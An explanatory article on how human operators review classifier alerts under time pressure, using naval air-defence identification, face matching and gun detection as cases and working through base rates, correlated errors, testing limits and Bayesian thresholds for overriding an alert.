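# Human Review of Machine Identifications Under Time Pressure

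## What operators are asked to check

An identification classifier is a program that sorts aircraft, faces, objects or buildings into classes such as friend, hostile, weapon or match. An alert is its report that something belongs to the class people are looking for. In many systems a person, the operator, must accept, reject or question the alert before anyone fires a missile, makes an arrest or locks down a school. The operator's job is to catch the classifier's mistakes, and there may be days to do it or only a few seconds.

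### One track on a warship

Suppose a destroyer is escorting merchant ships through the southern Red Sea, within range of Houthi missiles from Yemen. A symbol labeled as an incoming missile appears on a console in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The operator has well under a minute. In the *60 Minutes* broadcast transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason said that the crew can see an anti-ship ballistic missile when it is one to two minutes away, and that the captain then has 9 to 15 seconds to choose a response. Most of what happens before the symbol appears is out of the crew's sight.

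Identification starts with detection. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes Navy surveillance that often reached beyond 300 nautical miles and could pick up more than 100 aircraft at once, but might detect an anti-ship missile only a few seconds before impact. Operators cannot see anything the sensors have missed, so an empty patch of screen may be empty sky or a gap in radar coverage.

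The combat system then links repeated detections into a track, which is an estimate of one object's position, altitude, speed and heading. Ships and aircraft share their tracks, so the symbol on an operator's screen may come from another ship or aircraft's radar. The operator receives the finished track, and its symbol may not show that the software has combined echoes from two different objects.

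The next step is to classify each track. On ships with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, a sailor can assign the identity by hand, or the crew can switch on rules that do it automatically (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). These rules use the track's location, speed, course and response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A separate rule removes tracks from the display when they fit preset criteria for clutter, such as weather. If that rule removes a real aircraft, operators will not see it and so will not review the mistake.

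A missing IFF answer may mean that the aircraft is hostile, that its transponder is off, or that the ship's own equipment has failed. Crews do not always know which. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg wrongly believed IFF was working when the ship shot down an American jet in December 2024. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned sailors that the equipment might be malfunctioning and advised them to get other aircraft to look at the contact. If time was short and no correct answer came, they were to assume the aircraft was an enemy. Under that rule, a crew without time to check further would treat a friendly aircraft as an enemy if its transponder was off.

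The 1994 consoles showed a flat map from above, on which each track's symbol gave its location, speed, heading and identity. The map did not show altitude. To find it, the operator had to select the track with a trackball, press a button and read a panel of text, then watch the number change to learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The identity label was therefore among the easiest things to read, while altitude information that might contradict it took work to find. *Air Threat Assessment*, a Navy-sponsored 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher, reported that a typical combat information center had over 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats, and that crews still wrote some critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad.

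To review a label, the crew compares it with whatever else they know. Liebhaber and Feher summarise studies of Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs. They drew on 18 cues in all and typically used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most influential cues were the track's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a commercial air lane and radar emissions. Participants began with an idea of what the aircraft was and checked the cues against it. The researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to a different idea when a cue did not fit. Participants fitted the cue into their first idea, and in about 36% of such cases they gave an explanation for the mismatch. The studies did not test machine labels, but a label is an obvious source for the first idea, and when it is the source, the crew's check may be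 weaker than it looks.

Finally, the crew can hold fire, issue a warning, send an aircraft to investigate, or shoot. In one Aegis setting, the system picks out threatening tracks and notifies a sailor, who must order the engagement before it fires. In another, it fires on tracks that meet set parameters unless a sailor halts it, so a sailor who hesitates allows the launch.

### Faces, guns and targets

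A police face match follows the same steps, with a photograph in place of a radar echo. A program converts the picture of an unknown suspect into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for stored photographs and returns the closest faces. The examiner sees the suspect's face and a candidate's side by side, often with a similarity score, but cannot tell from this whether the suspect is in the database. If the suspect is absent, the top candidate is the stranger who looks most like them. The examiner can usually take hours or days, and can look for other kinds of evidence, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime.

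Gun-detection software searches video for shapes that resemble a firearm and sends a frame or short clip to a reviewer, who has seconds or a few minutes to check whether the object is a gun. The reviewer can look at the object more closely, but only from the camera's angle and at its resolution. Waiting for a better view takes time that the people in the building may not have.

A program can propose a military target without relying on any single image, by combining phone records, movements and personal contacts to classify a person as a member of an armed group or a building as serving one. The officer who reviews the proposal sees a name or a location and perhaps a summary, and may have no way to tell which records produced the result. Some targets are fleeting, but others stay in place long enough that an officer could in principle spend days reviewing them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026),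 which draws on Human Rights Watch and press reporting, describes officers who spent as little as twenty seconds on a target before approving it, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic and not examining how the system had reached its classification.

### The four outcomes

A classifier that sorts cases into threats and non-threats can be right in two ways and wrong in two. The invented counts below are for a system that judges 1,000 tracks, 20 of which are missiles.

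| | Missile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 (correct alerts) | 49 (false alarms) | 67 |
| No alert | 2 (misses) | 931 (correct silences) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real threats that the classifier fails to flag, here 2 of 20 missiles, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tracks that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. But only 18 of the 67 alerts are correct, because harmless tracks far outnumber missiles.

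Most classifiers compute a score for each case and give an alert when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system would catch one or both of the missed missiles but flag more than 49 harmless tracks. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless tracks but miss more missiles. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, without making the classifier better at telling missiles from airliners, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes a case where a false alarm may cause only needless braking and a delay, while a miss can lead to the train hitting someone. On a warship, a false alarm can lead the crew to shoot down an airliner full of passengers, so a low threshold is not a safe default there.

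An operator who checks only the alerts in the table sees 67 cases. Suppose the operator rejects 40 of the 49 false alarms but also 3 of the 18 real missiles. False alarms fall from 49 to 9, and misses rise from 2 to 5. A shop looking for thieves would accept that trade, but a ship might not survive the additional misses. The 2 missiles that the classifier missed stay missed unless somebody also watches the tracks that raised no alert.

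### Following the label and rejecting it

An override is an operator's decision to act against the classifier's label. An operator may hold fire on a track labelled hostile or challenge one labelled friendly, and either override may be wrong.

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its silence, more than the available evidence warrants. Acting on a wrong alert is an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came is an error of omission. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also divide the bias by what the operator knew. In the weak form, the operator never looks at contrary evidence that was within easy reach. In the strong form, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. An operator who never selects a contradicting altitude readout would show the weak form, and one who reads it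 and dismisses it would show the strong form.

They also argue that some errors that look like automation bias are not. If an operator had no reasonable chance to check, because of the workload or a lack of time, the fault lies with whoever arranged the work. This seems right, and training people to be sceptical does little for someone who has no time to look anything up. It is also hard to diagnose the bias from accident records, because they may show that an operator followed a wrong label without showing what that operator could have checked.

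Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people discounted or overrode an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm fail, even where it demonstrably did better than human judgement.

Compliance means acting when the aid gives an alert, and reliance means not acting when it gives none, whether or not the operator is right to do so. A guard who runs to the door at every gun alert is complying, and one who reads a newspaper until an alert comes is relying. The same guard can do a lot of one and little of the other, so a single measure of "trust" in the machine may hide the difference. False alarms and misses may also affect operators differently. The paper on train operation reports that earlier studies often found false alarms more damaging to performance and trust,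 but most of those studies used targets that were hard to see. In a study with easily spotted errors, false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust.

### Where the time pressure comes from

The crew must decide before the missile arrives. They can gain time only by detecting it sooner or by getting through the steps before the decision faster.

A queue creates pressure even when no single case is urgent. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 test answers. That is under 15 seconds per answer, about the same time Smith described for a missile. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Managers can shorten a queue by adding reviewers or raising the threshold, though a higher threshold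 causes more misses.

Commanders and managers can also create time pressure directly, by requiring a set number of approvals per day or by treating a slow reviewer as a bad one. If nothing about a building requires an answer in twenty seconds, the organisation is causing the hurry and can end it with an order. The sources of pressure can overlap, as when a crew under missile attack has both a deadline for each track and a queue of tracks.

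### What review has to achieve

Evaluating human review means finding out whether, and under what conditions, it makes the final decision better than the machine's label alone. Many studies answer an easier question, which is whether people do better with the machine than without it, and they usually do. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 results, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI on its own, people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

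Much depends on whether the human or the AI is the better judge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that losses appeared on decision tasks, which include accepting or rejecting an identification, and gains on creating content. These are averages over very different jobs, and *AutoAnalysis* found that results varied widely around them. They give a reason to doubt that review always helps, but they don't establish whether it helps when the reviewer is a radar operator or a face examiner.

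Organisations often buy such systems because people make mistakes, and then, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out, appoint the same people to check the machine. This can still work if the person has information the classifier lacks, such as a flight schedule, a second camera or an alibi. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding goals for a reviewer: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and intervening so selectively that the pair outperforms either alone. An operator reviewing a single identification must at least be able to detect errors, but that is not enough if the operator also rejects too many correct alerts.

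Faas and colleagues take four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when intervention is called for, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. The operator on the destroyer may well have the power, self-control and motivation. Knowledge is most in doubt, because with 9 to 15 seconds left, there may be nothing else on the console that can still show the operator that the label is wrong.

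## How classification errors differ from sensor faults

A crew can often tell whether its radar is working, because the equipment tests itself, technicians log breakdowns, and a failed receiver may leave the display blank. None of these reveals a wrong label from a working system, so a crew that takes "no faults" to mean "no errors" will trust the label too much.

### Faults per hour and errors per case

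Engineers measure sensor faults over time, usually as a mean time between failures. If a receiver averages 2,000 hours between failures and has a constant hazard, meaning the risk is the same in every hour of use, the probability of a fault during a six-hour watch is 1 − e^(−6/2000). This is about 0.3%, or roughly one watch in 330.

Testers measure classification errors as a fraction of the cases judged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tracks and 1,000 harmless tracks pass during a six-hour watch, the operator should expect about ten false alarms even when every component is working properly. Dividing by six gives an hourly rate, but that rate holds only for the same amount of traffic. On a night with 60 harmless tracks, the same classifier would average less than one false alarm per watch.

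### What changes the error rate

A classifier's error rate depends on what it is classifying, whereas a receiver is about as likely to break down when the aircraft overhead are airliners as when they are bombers. The error rate measured in a test is an average over the test cases, some of which are harder than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of airliners at cruising height and 5% of small aircraft flying low. If one harmless track in ten is a low flyer, its false positive rate is about 1%. If half are low flyers, the same software has a false positive rate of 2.75%.

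*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how a change in the mix of requests affected a classifier of user requests. The classifier could decline to answer, and its settings were based on data in which about 6% of requests fit none of its categories. When that proportion rose to 30%, only 75% of its answers were correct. Adjusting the settings to the new mix brought the share of correct answers back to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. Making that adjustment exactly also requires knowing the new mix, and a crew entering unfamiliar waters may not know it.

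Heat and vibration wear out sensors, but a classifier can go wrong because of a change that damages nothing. In *From Benchmark to Deployment* (2026), a program that identified fabrics from photographs got only 58% right on pictures from an archive not used in its training. The archive's photographers had framed the cloth differently and left measuring rulers at the edges. Training on more varied framing and averaging the program's answers over several crops of each picture raised accuracy to about 73%. Identifying fabrics is very different from identifying weapons, but a gun detector moved to a camera with a different angle faces the same kind of change.

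An enemy can also deliberately cause classification errors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the US Congress on friendly fire, described software that would recognise aircraft from details in their radar echoes. An enemy who learned which details the software used could suppress or alter them, so the methods would have to stay secret even from some allies. Enemies can also jam sensors, but jamming often leaves visible interference, whereas a well-disguised aircraft produces a clean track with the wrong label.

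### Why a self-test misses a wrong label

A built-in test can feed a known signal into a receiver and check that the output is correct. Testing a label the same way would require the aircraft's true identity, which the classifier is meant to estimate.

The usual substitute is the classifier's confidence score, which can fail when conditions change. On the archive photographs, an operator who wanted 95% accuracy could have used the fabric program's scores to accept only 1.6% of its answers without checking them. After the retraining, this rose to 33%. A high score on an unfamiliar case is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct. Researchers are still working on how to catch confident mistakes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests one method on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

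Classification errors also tend to repeat. If the software mistakes one airliner's descent for an attack, it will probably mislabel the next airliner on the same path, so asking it again does little good. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had language models make rough numerical estimates many times. The errors of separate runs of one model had a correlation of about 0.91, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. At that level, thirty runs are worth about 1.1 independent estimates. The models estimated quantities rather than classifying tracks, but a "hostile" label that stays on the screen for ten seconds poses the same problem. If the classifier has received no new data in that time, the operator still has only one piece of evidence.

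### Why a second classifier may add little

Backup equipment works well against random faults. If two receivers each have a 0.3% chance of failing during a watch, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same watch is 0.3% of 0.3%, or about one in 110,000.

Two classifiers rarely achieve this, because the same cases fool both. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximate formula for two classifiers with the same small error rate p, whose errors have correlation ρ:

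chance that both are wrong ≈ ρp + p²

A classifier with a 1% error rate is wrong in 100 cases out of 10,000. If a second classifier has the same error rate and its errors are uncorrelated with the first's, both are wrong in 1 case, so the second removes 99% of the errors. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in about 60 cases, and the second removes only about two-fifths.

Researchers trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small colour pictures. When both networks learned from the same examples, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training examples lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 in the eighth of cases where the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the eighth where they were least confident. Two confident programs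 that agree may therefore be a poor check on each other. The researchers could train networks to make unrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate.

The 2021 experiments used small networks and simple pictures. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested modern object detectors in a driving simulator. They measured coverage, the share of detections that at least one detector in a group got right. One detector alone had 81% coverage. Adding a newer model from the same family raised coverage to 85%, and adding one with a different design instead raised it to between 85% and 92%, depending on the design. Design evidently mattered more than in the 2021 experiments. Running the original detector on images from five cameras, mounted in a row 30 centimetres apart, gave 90%, about the same as adding one detector of a well-chosen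 design. The cameras captured nearly the same scene, so this result doesn't show how much a different kind of sensor would add.

Coverage is also a best case, because somebody still has to work out which detector is right. With five different detectors, coverage reached 96%, but the share that all five got right fell to 63%. A crew with five detectors could have to choose between conflicting identifications under time pressure.

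Large models trained by different companies share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, so improving accuracy may not make errors more independent. When the team had some models grade others, the graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A model that checks another's labels could likewise miss the errors they share.

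Models that interpret pictures also tend to make the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 of them on questions about images and calculated that together they were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. A majority vote can also be less accurate overall than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98%, but a user would have had no way of knowing which.

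A second source helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, notes that an observer's eyesight should not depend on whether an aircraft's transponder is working, so the two give nearly independent evidence. An identity that arrives over the command network is harder to judge because it may come from an earlier check with the same kind of sensor. If another ship labels a track hostile because it got no IFF reply, and the operator's own ship gets no reply either, the crew may be treating one broken transponder as two separate pieces of evidence.

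### Faults that behave like errors

Sensor faults and classification errors differ less clearly in practice. Some faults depend on conditions, and a self-test can miss them. A loose connector, for example, may lose contact only when the ship vibrates at speed, and pass every test in harbour. Assuming a constant hazard rate is also a simplification, since worn equipment fails more often.

Sensors can fail together as well. Two radars that share a power supply both stop working if it fails, and two copies of one program can crash on the same unexpected input. Engineers call these common-cause failures and try to prevent them by making the backup different from the original. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that this is hard with learned components, though a conventional program can sometimes monitor the learned one. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based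 safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of the research, found no method for identifying common-cause failures in such systems.

The sensor faults most like classification errors are silent ones, in which the sensor keeps sending plausible but wrong data. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested a mild fault of this kind. Twenty-four people played infantry soldiers in a simulation and tried to shoot only enemies, using a hand-held display of friendly positions. When the positions lagged by 10 seconds, participants hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friends. Telling them about the lag did not solve the problem, and this may have been because they had no practical way to work out where each friend had gone.

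### What a test can establish

Engineers can test a receiver's fault rate by running many receivers for many hours. To test a classifier, they need cases with known answers, and they need a great many to show that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of classifying N independent cases correctly is (1 − 0.0001)^N, which falls to 5% when N reaches about 30,000. A tester who sees no errors in that many cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

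Under the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in N cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/N. A perfect score on 300 cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. If the tester finds one error, the number of cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The cases must be independent and representative, and both conditions are hard to meet. Thousands of video frames of one man holding an umbrella amount to little more than one case. Gottschalk and colleagues, who derive the same rule for self-driving cars, assume a car must travel between 1 and 10 metres before a new frame adds much. Even so, they estimate that proving a car's vision system safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames.

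Misses are harder to test than false alarms, because demonstrating a low miss rate takes 30,000 real threats. A navy can record that many airliners, but it is unlikely to have recordings of that many missile attacks. It therefore has to use exercises and simulations, and the result depends on how closely these resemble the enemy's attacks.

Splitting the system into two classifiers would reduce the testing needed only if their errors were known to be independent. A tester could then show that both are wrong together in fewer than 1 case in 10,000 by showing that each is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, which takes about 370 error-free cases per classifier. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the errors are independent takes about as many cases as testing the pair directly.

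A passed test is evidence only about cases like those in the test. Statisticians call a change in the cases distribution shift. In its more difficult form, the cases look the same as before but the right answer has changed, as when an enemy starts flying a type of aircraft that only allies used to fly. *Available Guardrails* simulated this by changing the right answers without changing the inputs. After a 5% shift, recalibrating with fresh labelled data restored accuracy on the answered cases to 91%, but roughly halved the number answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system declined to answer anything. Monitoring was slow to detect a 2.5% shift, with a detection rate of only 11.3% within the first 2,000 checks.

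Many monitoring methods also work on batches. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes tests that compare a whole batch of overhead images with the training data from scores for single images. A batch test can show that this month's images differ from the training images, which is a good reason to retest the classifier, but it does not show an officer whether the label on one building is wrong.

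### What a missing IFF reply means

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a fault can lead to a misidentification. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one such system, the Mark XII, in which a ship sends radio pulses at 1.03 gigahertz in the direction its radar is pointing. A transponder on the aircraft receives them and answers at 1.09 gigahertz. The spacing of the pulses determines which question is being asked. Airliners use the same frequencies to give air traffic controllers an identifying code and their altitude.

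The military also needs a reply that an enemy cannot fake. In Mark XII's encrypted mode, called Mode 4, the ship's query contains up to 32 coded pulses. A friendly transponder replies only if the code is valid, sending back three pulses after a delay that can carry information. Both sides must load the current secret keys. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes a newer mode with a last-chance query that a ship or aircraft sends before it fires. A friendly transponder answers this query even when its pilot has left it in standby, but it cannot answer if it is broken.

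A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the keys. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since the transponder may have failed, its keys may be out of date, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. An airliner cannot answer the encrypted query. Pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that during the Vietnam War they switched IFF off when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that replying to a query would give them away.

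The probability that an aircraft is hostile if it doesn't answer depends on how reliably friendly aircraft answer and on how many of the tracks are hostile. The table uses 1,000 tracks and assumes that every aircraft is either a friend with a transponder or a hostile that never answers.

| Hostile tracks | Share of friends that answer | Silent hostiles | Silent friends | Silent tracks that are hostile |
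|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 100 | 80% | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| 100 | none (the ship's own equipment has failed) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 10 | 20 | 34% |

In the top row, a silent track is probably hostile. If only 80% of friendly aircraft reply, a silent track is probably a friend, although the crew sees the same missing reply on the screen. If the ship's own equipment fails, silence gives no information about the track, and the chance that it is hostile stays at 10%, as it was before the ship sent its query. A maintenance log would record this as one fault, but a crew that did not know about it, like the crew of the Gettysburg, could misidentify every friendly aircraft in range.

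The bottom row shows why a missing reply is weaker evidence of an enemy for the side that controls the air. Even when 98% of friends answer, two out of three silent tracks are friends, because there are so many friends. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about wars in which the United States has overwhelming air superiority, and expected that a missing reply would probably not justify firing.

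Hostile tracks may sometimes appear to answer. Ralston uses made-up figures in which 60% of friends and 10% of hostiles give a positive response. If 10% of tracks are hostile, a track that answers has about a 2% chance of being hostile, and one that stays silent has a 20% chance. A reply is still much stronger evidence that a track is friendly than silence is that it is hostile.

To identify an enemy, the crew needs positive evidence, such as a take-off from an enemy airfield or radar transmissions that only the enemy uses. Interpreting that evidence raises the problems of classification again. One method recognises a jet by how its spinning engine blades alter the radar echo, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this identifies the engine, not the aircraft. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport, for example, use the same engine. Similar confusion arises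 when allies and enemies own the same equipment. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy.

When there is no positive evidence that an aircraft is friendly or hostile, the rules of engagement determine how crews treat it. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 report, describes Navy crews defending an aircraft carrier in wartime, who assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because a single attacker that gets through can do enormous damage. Fighter pilots defending a wide area, with more layers of defence behind them, instead assume that an unknown aircraft may be a friend until they have evidence that it is hostile. A broken transponder could therefore get a pilot shot down near the carrier but make no difference over the wider area.

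## Calculating what an alert is worth and when to override it

The calculation for a missing IFF reply also works for a classifier's alerts. It needs the miss rate, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of real threats among the cases the classifier processes. Suppose a ship's classifier misses 5% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a quiet day it processes 1,000 tracks, of which 2 are hostile, and in a raid it processes 100, of which 30 are hostile.

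### Counting the correct alerts

Over 100 quiet days, the ship detects 200 hostile tracks and 99,800 harmless ones. The classifier flags 190 of the hostile tracks and 998 of the harmless ones, so only 190 of its 1,188 alerts are correct, or 16%. Over 100 raids, the ship detects 3,000 hostile tracks and 7,000 harmless ones. The classifier flags 2,850 of the hostile tracks and 70 of the harmless ones, so about 98% of its alerts are correct.

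These percentages are the classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. The software has the same error rates in both cases, and only the traffic differs. An operator who learned during a raid to trust every alert would be wrong five times out of six on a quiet day.

Bayes' theorem puts the count into a formula. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then:

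positive predictive value = (1 − m)b / [(1 − m)b + f(1 − b)]

On the quiet day, 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.00998), or 16%, of alerts are correct. False alarms make up most of the denominator, so eliminating every miss would raise the figure only to 17%. Making half the alerts correct would require cutting the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.19%. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds have this problem when danger is rare, and that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars.

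An unflagged track is also more likely to be hostile during a raid, at about 1 in 47 compared with about 1 in 10,000 on quiet days. The crew therefore has the most reason to watch unflagged tracks when it also has the most correct alerts to handle.

### The same sum in odds

Odds give the answer faster. The odds that a track is hostile are the chance that it is hostile divided by the chance that it is harmless. The likelihood ratio of an alert is how many times more probable an alert is if the track is hostile than if it is harmless, here 0.95/0.01 = 95. Bayes' theorem then becomes:

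odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

On the quiet day, the odds start at 2/998 and rise to 0.19. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 16%. In the raid, the odds start at 30/70 and rise to 40.7, a probability of 98%.

Some programs display a probability that already includes a base rate, and that base rate may be wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a correction for cases where only the mix of threats and non-threats has changed. To apply it, divide the displayed odds by the old base-rate odds and multiply by the new ones. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks shows 99% for a track on a quiet day, when the base-rate odds of a hostile track are 1 to 499. The displayed odds of 99 to 1 become 99 to 499, a probability of about 17%.

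The opposite mistake is to correct for the base rate twice. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes a standard military process, already used in naval and ground-based air defence, that combines sensor evidence with an estimate of the local traffic called the force mix ratio. An operator who discounted its "hostile" label because attacks are rare would count that rarity twice. When a label arrives from another ship over a data link, the operator cannot see what went into it, so Bodenmüller prefers that ships exchange the likelihoods instead.

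### Adding the operator's judgement

Suppose the operator checks each flagged track against a flight schedule and a camera, neither of which the classifier uses. The operator says "not hostile" for 30% of hostile tracks and 90% of harmless ones. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third, so it divides the odds that the track is hostile by three.

An operator's "not hostile" lowers the probability that the track is hostile from 16% to about 6% on the quiet day, but only from 98% to about 93% in the raid. If that judgment always stopped the crew from firing, then over the 100 raids it would spare 63 harmless aircraft and let through 855 correctly flagged attackers. To bring the probability below 50% in a raid, the operator would need evidence at least 41 times more probable from a harmless track than from a hostile one. A valid encrypted IFF reply might be that strong, but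 a vague impression that the track looks like an airliner is not.

The operator's verdict of "hostile" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1, or 7, which raises the quiet-day probability from 16% to 57%. Without an alert, the same verdict would raise it from 0.2% to only 1.4%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's can justify treatment on its own, but the two together may.

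### The probability at which to act

A probability of 57% does not settle whether to fire. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C_F the cost of a wrong action and C_M the cost of a miss. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − p)C_F, because the track may be harmless. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pC_M. Firing has the lower expected cost when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to:

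p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the crew should act when the alert is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong shot is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80%. It can also be well below 50%, as when a bank in Elkan's example refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors have a similar rule for when to treat a patient without further tests, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The threshold is lower for a severely ill patient, because withholding treatment would do more harm.

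Each cost must be the difference in outcome between acting and not acting. C_M is how much worse it is to hold fire than to shoot when the track is hostile, so if the ship's interceptor works only half the time, C_M is roughly half the damage an attacker would do. Elkan found an error of this kind in a published table of loan costs, which assigned different costs to refusing a loan depending on whether the customer would have repaid, although the bank's cash position is the same either way.

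The table applies the rule to an alert that the operator has checked.

| Cost of a wrong action compared with a miss | Act above | On a quiet day | In a raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | Follow the operator | Act whatever the operator says |
| Equal | 50% | Follow the operator | Act whatever the operator says |
| 4 times | 80% | Hold whatever the operator says | Act whatever the operator says |
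| 19 times | 95% | Hold whatever the operator says | Follow the operator |

The operator's verdict changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the probability that the alert is correct if the operator disagrees with the label and the probability if the operator agrees. These are 6% and 57% on the quiet day, and 93% and over 99% in the raid. With a threshold of 80%, the crew should override every quiet-day alert, even if the operator agrees with the label. With a threshold of 95%, an operator who disagrees with the label in a raid is right to reject the alert, even though it is still 93% likely to be correct.

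Each action also has its own threshold. A radio warning does very little harm if the aircraft is not hostile, so a 6% chance that it is hostile may be enough to justify one.

Ralston applies the same rule to a made-up set of four identification sources. Their reliability determines how strongly each combination of readings points to an enemy, while the base rate and the harm from each kind of error determine how strong the evidence must be. When 90% of aircraft are friends, the system declares an aircraft hostile only if the evidence is at least 81 times more probable if the aircraft is hostile than if it is a friend. Only 13% of hostiles meet that standard, though another 65% are labeled "unknown, assume enemy", which does not necessarily lead to immediate engagement. When 99% are friends, no combination of readings is strong enough, and the least harmful policy is never to declare anything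 hostile.

### Fixed rules for combining two verdicts

Nobody does this arithmetic with 9 seconds left, so a commander may prefer to choose a simple rule in advance. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares acting only when human and machine both raise the alarm with acting when either does. Requiring both can suit rare threats because it cuts false alarms, while acting on either can suit common ones. Here are the errors each rule would produce in the running example if the operator judged every track.

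| Rule | Hostile missed, 100 quiet days | Harmless acted on, 100 quiet days | Hostile missed, 100 raids | Harmless acted on, 100 raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the classifier | 10 | 998 | 150 | 70 |
| Act only if both say hostile | 67 | 100 | 1,005 | 7 |
| Act if either says hostile | 3 | 10,878 | 45 | 763 |

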